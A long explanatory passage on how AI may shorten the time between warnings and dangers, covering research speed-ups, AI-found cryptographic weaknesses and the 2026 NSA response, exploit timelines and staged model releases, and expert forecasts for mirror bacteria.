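AI may also speed up individual scientists while leaving more topics neglected. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared scientists who use AI in their research with those who don't. According to the *Nature* version, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), AI users publish about three times as many papers, while AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by almost 5 percent. The threefold difference doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, because productive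 scientists may adopt new tools first, and a paper can be a small step.

The narrowing could matter more for lead times. If AI draws researchers towards crowded subjects with plenty of data, the next tool that comes from an unrelated field, as CRISPR did, could arrive later than we would expect from the hours saved. Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions. A 5 percent drop is small, however, and an AI system that reads across fields might make the connection between them anyway.

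### Single projects

The largest speed-ups come from projects where a computer can check the result. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, rewriting the proof so that a computer could check every step. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers, and the human proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, formalised it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

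No human team has done the same job, so Axiom's 24 days can't be compared directly with a human time. The nearest comparison is the odd order theorem, one early part of the classification. A team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of it in 2012, after six years, or about 90 times as long as Axiom took for the whole classification. The comparison is unfair to Gonthier's team, who also had to build many of the tools and much of the library of basic results. Even so, AI very likely made this kind of work at least tens of times faster.

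Axiom's agents worked on a theorem already known to be true. They had a detailed proof to follow, and proof-checking software showed immediately whether a step worked. A researcher looking for an unknown mechanism has none of these advantages. AI systems have also proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, but no speed-up factor can be calculated for those because nobody knows how long people would have needed.

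Protein design combines fast digital work with slow physical testing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which biologists usually do with specialised AI models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for designs aimed at five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported that about 11 percent of the designs bound their targets.

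AI can reduce the number of laboratory tests needed without eliminating them. If each design independently has an 11 percent chance of binding, a laboratory needs to test 26 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 1 percent, it would need to test about 300. A laboratory that can test 30 at once would need one round instead of ten, which could save months. It would still need that one round, and binding is only the first of several things a useful protein has to do.

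Larger claimed speedups often leave out the time needed for physical tests. FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI research laboratory, built a system called Robin that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, doing in hours the reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. Its later system, Kosmos, supposedly does six months of research in a day, a speedup of about 180 times. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that this figure is based on early users' estimates.

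AI can speed up physical measurement too. Harvard FAS reports that researchers have used it to scan the fine structure of brains seven times faster. Self-driving laboratories choose, run and analyse experiments in a continuous loop, within a field that people define. But King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, finds that most AI systems for science still automate a single task, and thinks the main difficulty now is joining the parts together.

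### Why the figures differ, and what they support

Many of these figures can be true at once because they measure different things. If a programmer spends 40 percent of the working week writing code and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole week's work takes 64 percent as long, which makes it about 1.6 times faster. Asked only about coding, the programmer would truthfully report a tenfold speedup. If some of the new code is nice to have but not needed, useful work speeds up by less than 1.6 times. If the project then has to wait for a laboratory, its completion date may hardly move.

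Benchmark scores are not enough to determine which of these figures applies. Chan and colleagues observe that benchmarks mainly test software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas, and that it's unclear how scores translate into productivity. They propose that companies run more trials comparing people working with and without AI, and record how researchers spend their time. Similar time records from biology laboratories would help show how much of a project is non-compressible, which is the second input to the formula.

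For now, the evidence supports rough ranges. The ranges in the table are a judgement about capable groups that use current AI heavily. Each range applies to a whole stage of a project, not just its fastest task.

| Kind of work | Plausible speed-up now | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2x to 10x, and far more where a computer can check each step | Anthropic's scenario for statistics, Cotra's estimate for researchers' work, Axiom Math |
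| Computation | 1.2x to 3x | METR's second trial, its survey and its assessment of Anthropic |
| Experiment | 1x to 2x | The trial with novices, growing backlogs, the lower figures in the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues |

The range for theory is the least certain because it depends on a model and a single argument about AI research. The range for experiments could be too low for a laboratory with good robots and too high for one studying slow-growing organisms.

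A ten-year project might consist of two years of theory, three of computation and five of experiments. With speedups at the low end of each range, it would take 8.5 years. With speedups of 10x for theory, 3x for computation and 2x for experiments, it would take 3.7 years, so the overall speedup is between 1.2x and 2.7x. Raising the experimental speedup from 2x to 3x would then save another ten months, compared with about two months from raising the theory speedup to 100x. However, randomised trials have measured AI's effect on experiments less than its effect on theory or computation.

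## Cryptography and software security: warning times observed under AI

AI systems have already produced dangerous findings in code-breaking and hacking, two fields that need almost no laboratory work. Quantum computers that could break encryption were foreseen more than thirty years ago and have still not been built, but for some flaws that AI has found, no time passed between the warning and the attack.

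### Thirty-two years of warning about quantum computers

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though others may be listening. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to perform but very hard to reverse. In the RSA system, for example, multiplying two large prime numbers takes an instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a practical amount of time. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different calculation and shorter keys. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which prove that a software update comes from its maker.

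In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer undo both calculations quickly. Experts could check his reasoning at once, so the warning date is unusually clear. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that such a computer still does not exist and could be years away.

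NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers to propose replacements in 2016. These **post-quantum** algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently.

| Date | Step | Years since Shor |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST calls for proposals | 22 |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards | 30 |
| January 2027 | New US national security systems must use the new algorithms | 32 |
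| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves | 36 |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows them | 41 |

"Deprecated" means that organisations may still use an algorithm but should accept the risk. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the 2030 date covers every approved key size. A 2024 draft would have applied it only to the shortest keys. US federal agencies must move sooner, by 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

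Two-thirds of the time between Shor's paper and the January 2027 rule passed before NIST asked for proposals in 2016. Choosing and writing the standards then took less than eight years. The delay before 2016 is weak evidence of how fast people could have responded, because quantum computers were tiny and few organisations felt any urgency.

Replacing cryptographic algorithms takes years because they are built into browsers, bank cards, cars, satellites and factory equipment. An organisation first has to find out where it uses the old ones. Then it updates what it can, replaces the rest, and checks that everything can still communicate. Both ends of a connection must support a new algorithm before either can use it.

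For secrets, this work has to finish well before the first suitable quantum computer is built, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have such a machine. If a hospital sends a medical record with the old encryption in 2029 and the patient wants it kept private for 25 years, that encryption has to hold until 2054. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a rule. Some secrets will leak if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the migration takes and *z* is the number of years until the machine arrives. Most signatures are less urgent, because they only need to be replaced before anyone can forge them.

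Better algorithms can also bring a code-breaking quantum computer closer without any progress in hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common RSA key would take 20 million quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million. The reduction came mostly from theoretical work, the kind AI speeds up most, though building the machine is a slow physical project.

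### Breaking a scheme before anyone relies on it

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers found using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further post-quantum standard. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. The shortened version scrambles the data seven times instead of at least ten. Neither result affected any system in use.

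The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Cryptographers had been able to study HAWK since 2022, though nobody knows how many hours they spent looking for such an attack. The result suggests that an AI system can take days to find an attack that cryptographers have missed for years.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK result by running code that broke a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The AES result was harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to check that it proves the theorem people care about. If AI produces many results like the AES one, people may receive warnings faster than they can judge them.

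The warning about HAWK was a working attack on the weaker version of the scheme. This left no time to prepare, but none was needed because nobody depended on HAWK. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, since so many new algorithms are still under evaluation. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptography depends on.

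### The lattice results of November 2026

NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the point nearest to a given position becomes very hard in hundreds of dimensions. The lattices in these standards have extra algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker.

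On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on some problems of this kind, found by an unreleased model. The company had sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Also on 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The attack needs a large quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*. Such an attack can still be useless at the sizes people use. The invented numbers below compare an exponential attack with a quasi-polynomial one that has a very large initial overhead.

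| Size *n* | Old attack: 2^*n* steps | New attack: 2^(200 + (log₂ *n*)²) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^264 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^281 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^300 |

At size 256, the new attack takes 256 times as many steps as the old one. At larger sizes it takes far fewer, though every step count in the table is still well beyond what is practical. CIRG found that Anthropic's attack on the NIST standards takes far more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. The discovery matters because users can no longer count on larger keys to add as much protection against quantum computers as people had believed.

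CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvement will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with far fewer resources. It also advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can, combine algorithms that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly. It advises NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient.

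Some results were reassuring. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and none on lattices without the extra structure. Other results strengthened the theory behind these unstructured lattices. Anthropic nevertheless told reporters it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

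This is close to an ordinary early warning. Before anyone could use the attack, researchers would have to vastly reduce the computation it requires, and someone would have to build a large quantum computer. AI might speed up the research a great deal, but building the computer would still take time.

### Weaknesses that remain secret

Two days later the US government announced that AI companies had privately told officials about a different problem, discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency, and two other government bodies said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the owners of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google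 and Microsoft, endorsed the call that night.

According to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, UK officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but saw no immediate threat. On 3 December NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition. It had published the final version of its retirement timetable 37 days earlier. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST was now promising a faster one.

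Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

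Others tried to guess what the companies had found, but none of their accounts establishes it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's advice discouraged and inferred that an ordinary computer might be able to attack elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect much of the internet. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken if any attack beats its promised level of security, even an impractical one. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice and called the migration a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

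The episode has more than one possible warning date. Officials and briefed experts could examine the reasons for the warning before December. One Reuters source said that Anthropic had held back its code-breaking research since October, which suggests that the government already knew by then. Everyone else received a general instruction to hurry on 2 December, but still cannot examine the reasons and lacks the details that would show which systems to fix first. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the AI companies found them. If it did, the feasibility date could be much earlier than the public warning.

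The response could still be fast because much of the work was already done. The new standards rely on different mathematics, so a migration designed to protect against quantum computers also protects against these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If NIST had started looking for replacements only after the AI findings and worked at its earlier pace, it would have published the first standards in about 2034.

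Even so, two of the world's best-funded technology companies need until well into 2027, and few other organisations have their staff or equipment. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will cost more and take important systems offline. He compares it with the software repairs made before the year 2000, but says it would lack the years of planning and testing that went into them.

### Whether to slow the research

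Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-assisted cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work had come to a near standstill in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research, let the agency see important findings first, and limit what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

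The case for a pause is that every new finding can leak, and organisations need years to replace what it exposes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But in their joint statement, the two companies defend continued testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that a pause mainly deprives defenders of knowledge if adversaries can find the same weakness.

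Goldwasser's argument is stronger if someone else would soon make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, both found weaknesses within the same few months, which supports it. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in code-breaking is similar, the pause has used up about two-thirds of it. But a model's general quality is an uncertain guide to its skill in a specialised field. A pause would make more sense if rivals were several years behind, because much of the migration could finish before they caught up.

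Secrecy may also reveal more than its supporters intend, because knowing that something is possible can help a rival, as with the atomic bomb. When the US government announced that AI had found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, it signalled to rival laboratories that the search was worth funding, and Valsorda tried to work out the target from the official advice alone. Keeping the announcement secret too would have removed that clue, but most organisations would then have had no reason to hurry.

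The last major US attempt to control cryptography, in the 1990s, gives little reason for optimism. The government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually gave up. Officials have more to control now, because AI models need expensive computers and a few specialised companies build the best ones, but they still have little control over foreign laboratories.

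### From the disclosure of a flaw to its use

Attackers can exploit many software flaws much sooner than they could exploit a theoretical weakness in cryptography. For example, a flaw might let an outsider run commands on a company's server. The warning for such a flaw usually comes when the software's maker discloses it. The maker releases a repair, or patch, but the server stays exposed until someone installs it, which completes the response.

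In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from a patch's release to exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The last column of the table shows why this matters for a hypothetical organisation that patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every 30 days.

| Period | Average time to exploitation | Machines still exposed by then |
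|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | 63 days | 23% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 36% |
| 2021 to 2022 | 32 days | 48% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 89% |

To get back to 23 percent, the organisation would need to patch half of its remaining unpatched machines roughly every two and a half days. Many organisations cannot work that quickly because they have to test each patch and schedule a restart. A hospital scanner or a water pump may also depend on a supplier who seldom visits.

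These averages cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, a small minority of all disclosed flaws. They also leave out 97 of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, which had a negative lead time because attackers used them before a patch existed. VulnCheck (2025), another security company, reported in *State of Exploitation* that 32 percent of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day of disclosure, up from 24 percent in 2024.

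Warning times had already fallen to a matter of days before AI systems could attack software well on their own, so AI did not cause most of the fall. Attackers had better tools and more money, and some shared or sold working attacks.

### Staged release and the lag of open models

An AI company can give defenders time by letting them use a powerful model first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. About two months later, in June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

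It is hard to tell how much those months helped. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded from public evidence that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, while attackers can do a lot of damage by exploiting already disclosed ones. But a working attack can also help defenders decide which known flaws to repair first.

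OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September. It planned a broad release but initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Safeguards and restricted access work only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an **open-weight** model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The time such a model takes to match the company's is therefore a rough limit on how long defenders can rely on the company's controls. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the general gap on benchmarks at about three months.

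| Gap assumed | Open equivalent, counting from April's restricted release | Counting from June's general release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 | December 2026 to January 2027 |

The two starting points matter because the gap measures how far apart the models are, not how a restricted release affects competitors. If others can catch up only by using the new model or studying its output, keeping it private for two months delays them by about two months. If they are making the same advances independently, it barely delays them, though selected defenders still get early access. An average gap may also be misleading for a model well ahead of the trend.

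In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems could be months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

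In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which was about three months after the June warning and days after the companies' letter. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all those the centre had seen. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones.

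So the warnings were right about the timing, but the first wave of attacks did not require the most advanced abilities. An attacker who tries known methods on 10,000 companies will probably find some that have not installed old patches, and needs only a cheap model to do it. The open-weight lag is therefore a poor guide to when such attacks begin. It is more useful for attacks that depend on the newest abilities.

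Most organisations could also already get the defences they needed. An extra six months of warning would help a company only if it used the time to install patches and replace old equipment instead of waiting until the attacks began.

### Why the intervals are so short

Developing an attack that runs on ordinary computers involves almost no non-compressible time. An AI system can test an idea in seconds, learn from failures and keep trying without a break. Thousands of copies can search different programs at once, and the finished attack is a file that others can copy. Few fields, if any, offer better conditions for a high speed-up factor.

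Quantum attacks are the exception in this field. AI could improve a quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography tomorrow, but nobody could run it without a quantum computer that may take many years to build.

Digital defenders also have advantages that biologists lack. A software company can write a patch once, send it to a billion devices, and withdraw it if it is flawed. Even so, digital responses have taken from days, for a single patch, to decades, for replacing public-key cryptography. AI can write and test new code quickly, but someone may still have to visit a power station to replace a controller that can't store the new code.

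## Expert estimates of when mirror bacteria could be built

An AI system can test a software attack in seconds, but building a mirror bacterium requires making and testing physical molecules. The scientists who warned about such organisms in December 2024 thought the first was at least a decade away, and the most common estimate since then is 10 to 30 years. Very few experts have said how AI would change that estimate. If AI doubled the speed of the work that takes up nine-tenths of that time, 10 to 30 years would become 5.5 to 16.5 years.

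### How reversed molecules could defeat natural defences

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Proteins work by binding to molecules whose shapes match theirs, so a natural protein usually can't bind to the mirror image of its normal partner. In a mirror bacterium, all the chiral molecules would be reversed. They would still fit one another, so the cell should work as well as an ordinary one and would behave differently only when it interacted with natural organisms.

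*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the *Science* article that carried the warning, explains that evolution could not produce a mirror cell. Evolution changes organisms in small steps, but making a mirror cell would require reversing every molecule at once. Animals, plants and microbes have therefore never had to defend themselves against one.

The human immune system first detects most bacteria through receptors that bind to molecules common to many species. Mirror-image versions of those molecules might not bind, and without that first detection, slower defences such as antibodies might not start properly either. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins were hard to cut into the fragments that immune cells present to one another, and did not reliably trigger antibody production.

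James Smith, a co-author who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to study the risk, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that inherited immune disorders suggest what infection with a mirror bacterium might be like. Some children lack a working version of the molecule that displays those fragments, and about three-quarters of them die before age ten unless they receive a bone marrow transplant. The comparison is indirect, because many of the germs that infect these children are adapted to living in people and a mirror bacterium would not be. But a bacterium that met almost no resistance might not need such adaptations, and the same one might infect people, livestock and crops.

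Smith's first question was what a mirror bacterium would eat, since many nutrients are also left- or right-handed. Some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so a mirror bacterium could use them. Adamala and colleagues think soil, water and living bodies contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow.

Outside the body, viruses and amoebae keep bacteria in check. To infect a bacterium, a virus has to attach to molecules on its surface and then use the machinery inside, and both would be reversed in a mirror bacterium. Amoebae might have trouble detecting or digesting mirror bacteria. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror-image antibiotics, but nobody could treat an ocean or a forest, so the authors doubt that medicines or resistant crops would be enough.

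### Disputes about the danger

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is weak. He said in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be far less dangerous than drug-resistant germs.

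Some of this can be tested. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Ireland finds the evidence on immunity less certain. For example, some of the sugars that help the immune system distinguish the body's own cells from invaders already come in both mirror-image forms, and critics of the warning point out that the immune system can recognise both.

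Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the warning, at first had a doubt much like Perrin's. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that he thought mammals could make antibodies against a molecule of any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the steps before antibodies are made, because the cells that recognize and grab an invader also rely on handed molecules. Perrin's animal studies show that the immune system can respond to some mirror fragments, but not that it would detect a living mirror bacterium in time.

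Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts the danger at "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but agrees that too much is unknown for a proper risk assessment. Participants in a September 2025 workshop also raised the lack of evidence for assessing the threat, and asked how quickly the immune system would respond and whether natural predators would attack a mirror organism (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026).

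The signatories do not claim certainty either. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in their technical report. Michael Kay, a signatory, has a professional interest in keeping the field open because he is an expert on mirror-image drugs. The University of Utah reports that he still thinks mirror life should remain hypothetical. He and his co-authors wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

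That puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, which is appropriate if a mistake would be irreversible and the benefits are small. It does not make the worst case likely. Researchers can settle part of the dispute without building a mirror bacterium, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules.

### The warning of 1992 and the warning of 2024

Chemists reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992. In response, chemists at Purdue University wrote to *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". They urged anyone hoping to synthesise life to think the matter through before starting. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to the National Academies workshop, also quotes a 2010 *Wired* article pointing out that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit it.

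The 1992 letter named the hazard and gave a reason, so 1992 could be taken as the warning date. But the letter dealt with the danger only briefly, and Adamala and colleagues write that nobody had completed a thorough analysis of the risks before theirs. The 299-page technical report of December 2024 covers both feasibility and harm, and experts in each field can check its claims, so 2024 is the better warning date. If the first mirror bacterium becomes feasible between 2034 and 2054, the lead time is 10 to 30 years from the report and 42 to 62 years from the letter.

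Scientists made little use of the 32 years in between. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation awarded $4 million that year, and Chinese and European funders also supported the field. John Glass, who attended the meeting and later signed the warning, told Ornes that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. Chemists were making larger mirror molecules and biologists were learning to build cells, but neither group knew how far the other had got.

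Around the same time, Kevin Esvelt, who had warned about gene drives, began studying the risk with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his concerns over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not find a flaw either. A larger group tried to disprove the idea through late 2023 and early 2024. The public warning came almost three years after the dinner.

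AI might have shortened this delay. Much of the relevant knowledge was in print but scattered across fields, and an AI system that read papers from all of them could perhaps have connected it by 2019. That would have added about five years to the lead time. AI might have done less to shorten the three years after the dinner, when specialists had to convince themselves and one another. Smith recalls that nearly everyone who hears the idea is sceptical at first, and people might have been even more sceptical of a warning written by a machine.

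### What the estimates say

According to the *Science* article, the capability to build mirror bacteria is "likely at least a decade away" and would need "large investments and major technical advances". The article gives no upper limit. Two of its authors gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Ireland attributes that range to the technical report and says it is based on current trends.

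Building mirror bacteria would take two advances, which Sebastian Oehm, another co-author, calls the ingredients and the recipe. Chemists would have to make mirror versions of all of a cell's parts, and someone would have to start up a living bacterium from entirely non-living parts. Neither has been done, so the timeline depends on progress in both fields.

The date also depends on money. Smith reports estimates that $500 million to $1 billion would be enough, and thinks spending on that scale could bring the date much closer. In Scientific American's *Deadly 'reverse' cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them*, one of his co-authors compares the effort to the Human Genome Project, which cost billions. Nobody is known to be spending anything close to this on a mirror bacterium. A government willing to fund a crash programme, as the United States was during the Second World War, could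 build one sooner than a forecast based on current trends would suggest.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adamala and colleagues | December 2024 | At least a decade |
| Two of the authors, in Think Global Health | 2025 | 10 to 30 years |
| George Church, as reported by Smith | 2025 | Possibly a couple of years |
| *The story of mirror life* | June 2025 | 10 to 50 years |
| Kalra and colleagues | July 2026 | Within the next few decades |
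| Glickstein and colleagues | November 2026 | 10 to 30 years |

Church, a Harvard geneticist, is the outlier in the table, yet he also signed the *Science* article, so people who signed it may still differ widely in their estimates. At the other extreme, Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, gave no date but told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

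These experts have said little about AI. The *Science* article does not mention it. Smith said that the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years does not really account for AI that could transform research, but he offered no adjusted figure. Relman told an audience at Stanford that a mirror organism is probably years away even with AI's help, according to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. The two statements are compatible, since "years" could mean four or fourteen. One open question at the National Academies workshop was which technological breakthroughs might shorten the time. RAND's summary of the November 2026 guide by Glickstein and colleagues repeats the 10-to-30-year range without stating the assumptions about AI behind it.

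The range also comes without probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts see a 2 percent or a 20 percent chance of a mirror bacterium within ten years. It has stayed the same since December 2024, so by November 2026 "within ten years" meant by November 2036 instead of December 2034. Experts may have decided that the work will take two years longer, but later writers more likely repeated a familiar number.

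Specialists also lack a good record of predicting when a missing tool will arrive, as shown by nuclear physicists in the 1930s and the researchers who struggled with gene drives before CRISPR. But Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who has followed the biosciences for about 35 years, finds that biology is almost always more complicated than people expect, which would make the longer estimates more plausible. Smith concludes that no single estimate deserves much confidence.

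### SpudCell

On 1 July 2026 the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a cell that a team led by Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart had assembled from non-living components. The university's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) called it a major breakthrough. SpudCell's molecules have the natural handedness, so it is not a mirror cell. Adamala is also the first author of the 2024 warning, which supported continued research on ordinary synthetic cells.

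SpudCell, a synthetic cell built by Adamala's team, takes in food, grows, copies its DNA and divides. According to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, other laboratories had already made synthetic cells that could grow or copy DNA, but the field had been stuck on division. Adamala's team combined these functions in one cell. When the researchers altered its DNA so that some cells grew larger, those cells had more descendants and became more common. This resembled natural selection, except that the researchers had made the changes themselves.

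The cells stop working properly after about five generations. *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) describes several possible reasons. SpudCell cannot build ribosomes, the structures that cells use to make proteins. The researchers supply it with ribosomes from the bacterium *E. coli*, but these deteriorate. Michael Jewett, a Stanford bioengineer who was not involved, suggests that growth and division may also dilute them.

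SpudCell also does not pass on its DNA reliably. The DNA is in several separate pieces, and SpudCell divides much more crudely than a living cell, so some descendants do not receive every piece. After five rounds, only about 30 percent had the full set. If the rate of loss is constant, about 79 percent of complete cells pass on a full set in each round, and only 9 percent would still have one after ten rounds. Engelhart says the team does not know exactly why the cells falter.

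Jack Szostak, who signed the 2024 warning and supervised Adamala's doctorate, told Quanta Magazine that he knew of no other artificial cell of this kind that had progressed so far. Adamala compares SpudCell to the Wright brothers' aircraft and a modern cell to an airliner. Jewett thinks researchers are still "pretty far away" from a cell that can fully reproduce itself. Experts consider SpudCell low-risk for now, according to BBC Science Focus' *This synthetic cell is a 'meaningful' step towards building life from scratch*.

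SpudCell is progress toward assembling a cell from parts, but it doesn't help produce the mirror-image molecules needed for a mirror bacterium. It also depends on parts from a living bacterium, and no living mirror bacterium exists to supply them. A mirror version is therefore further away than a photograph of SpudCell dividing might suggest.

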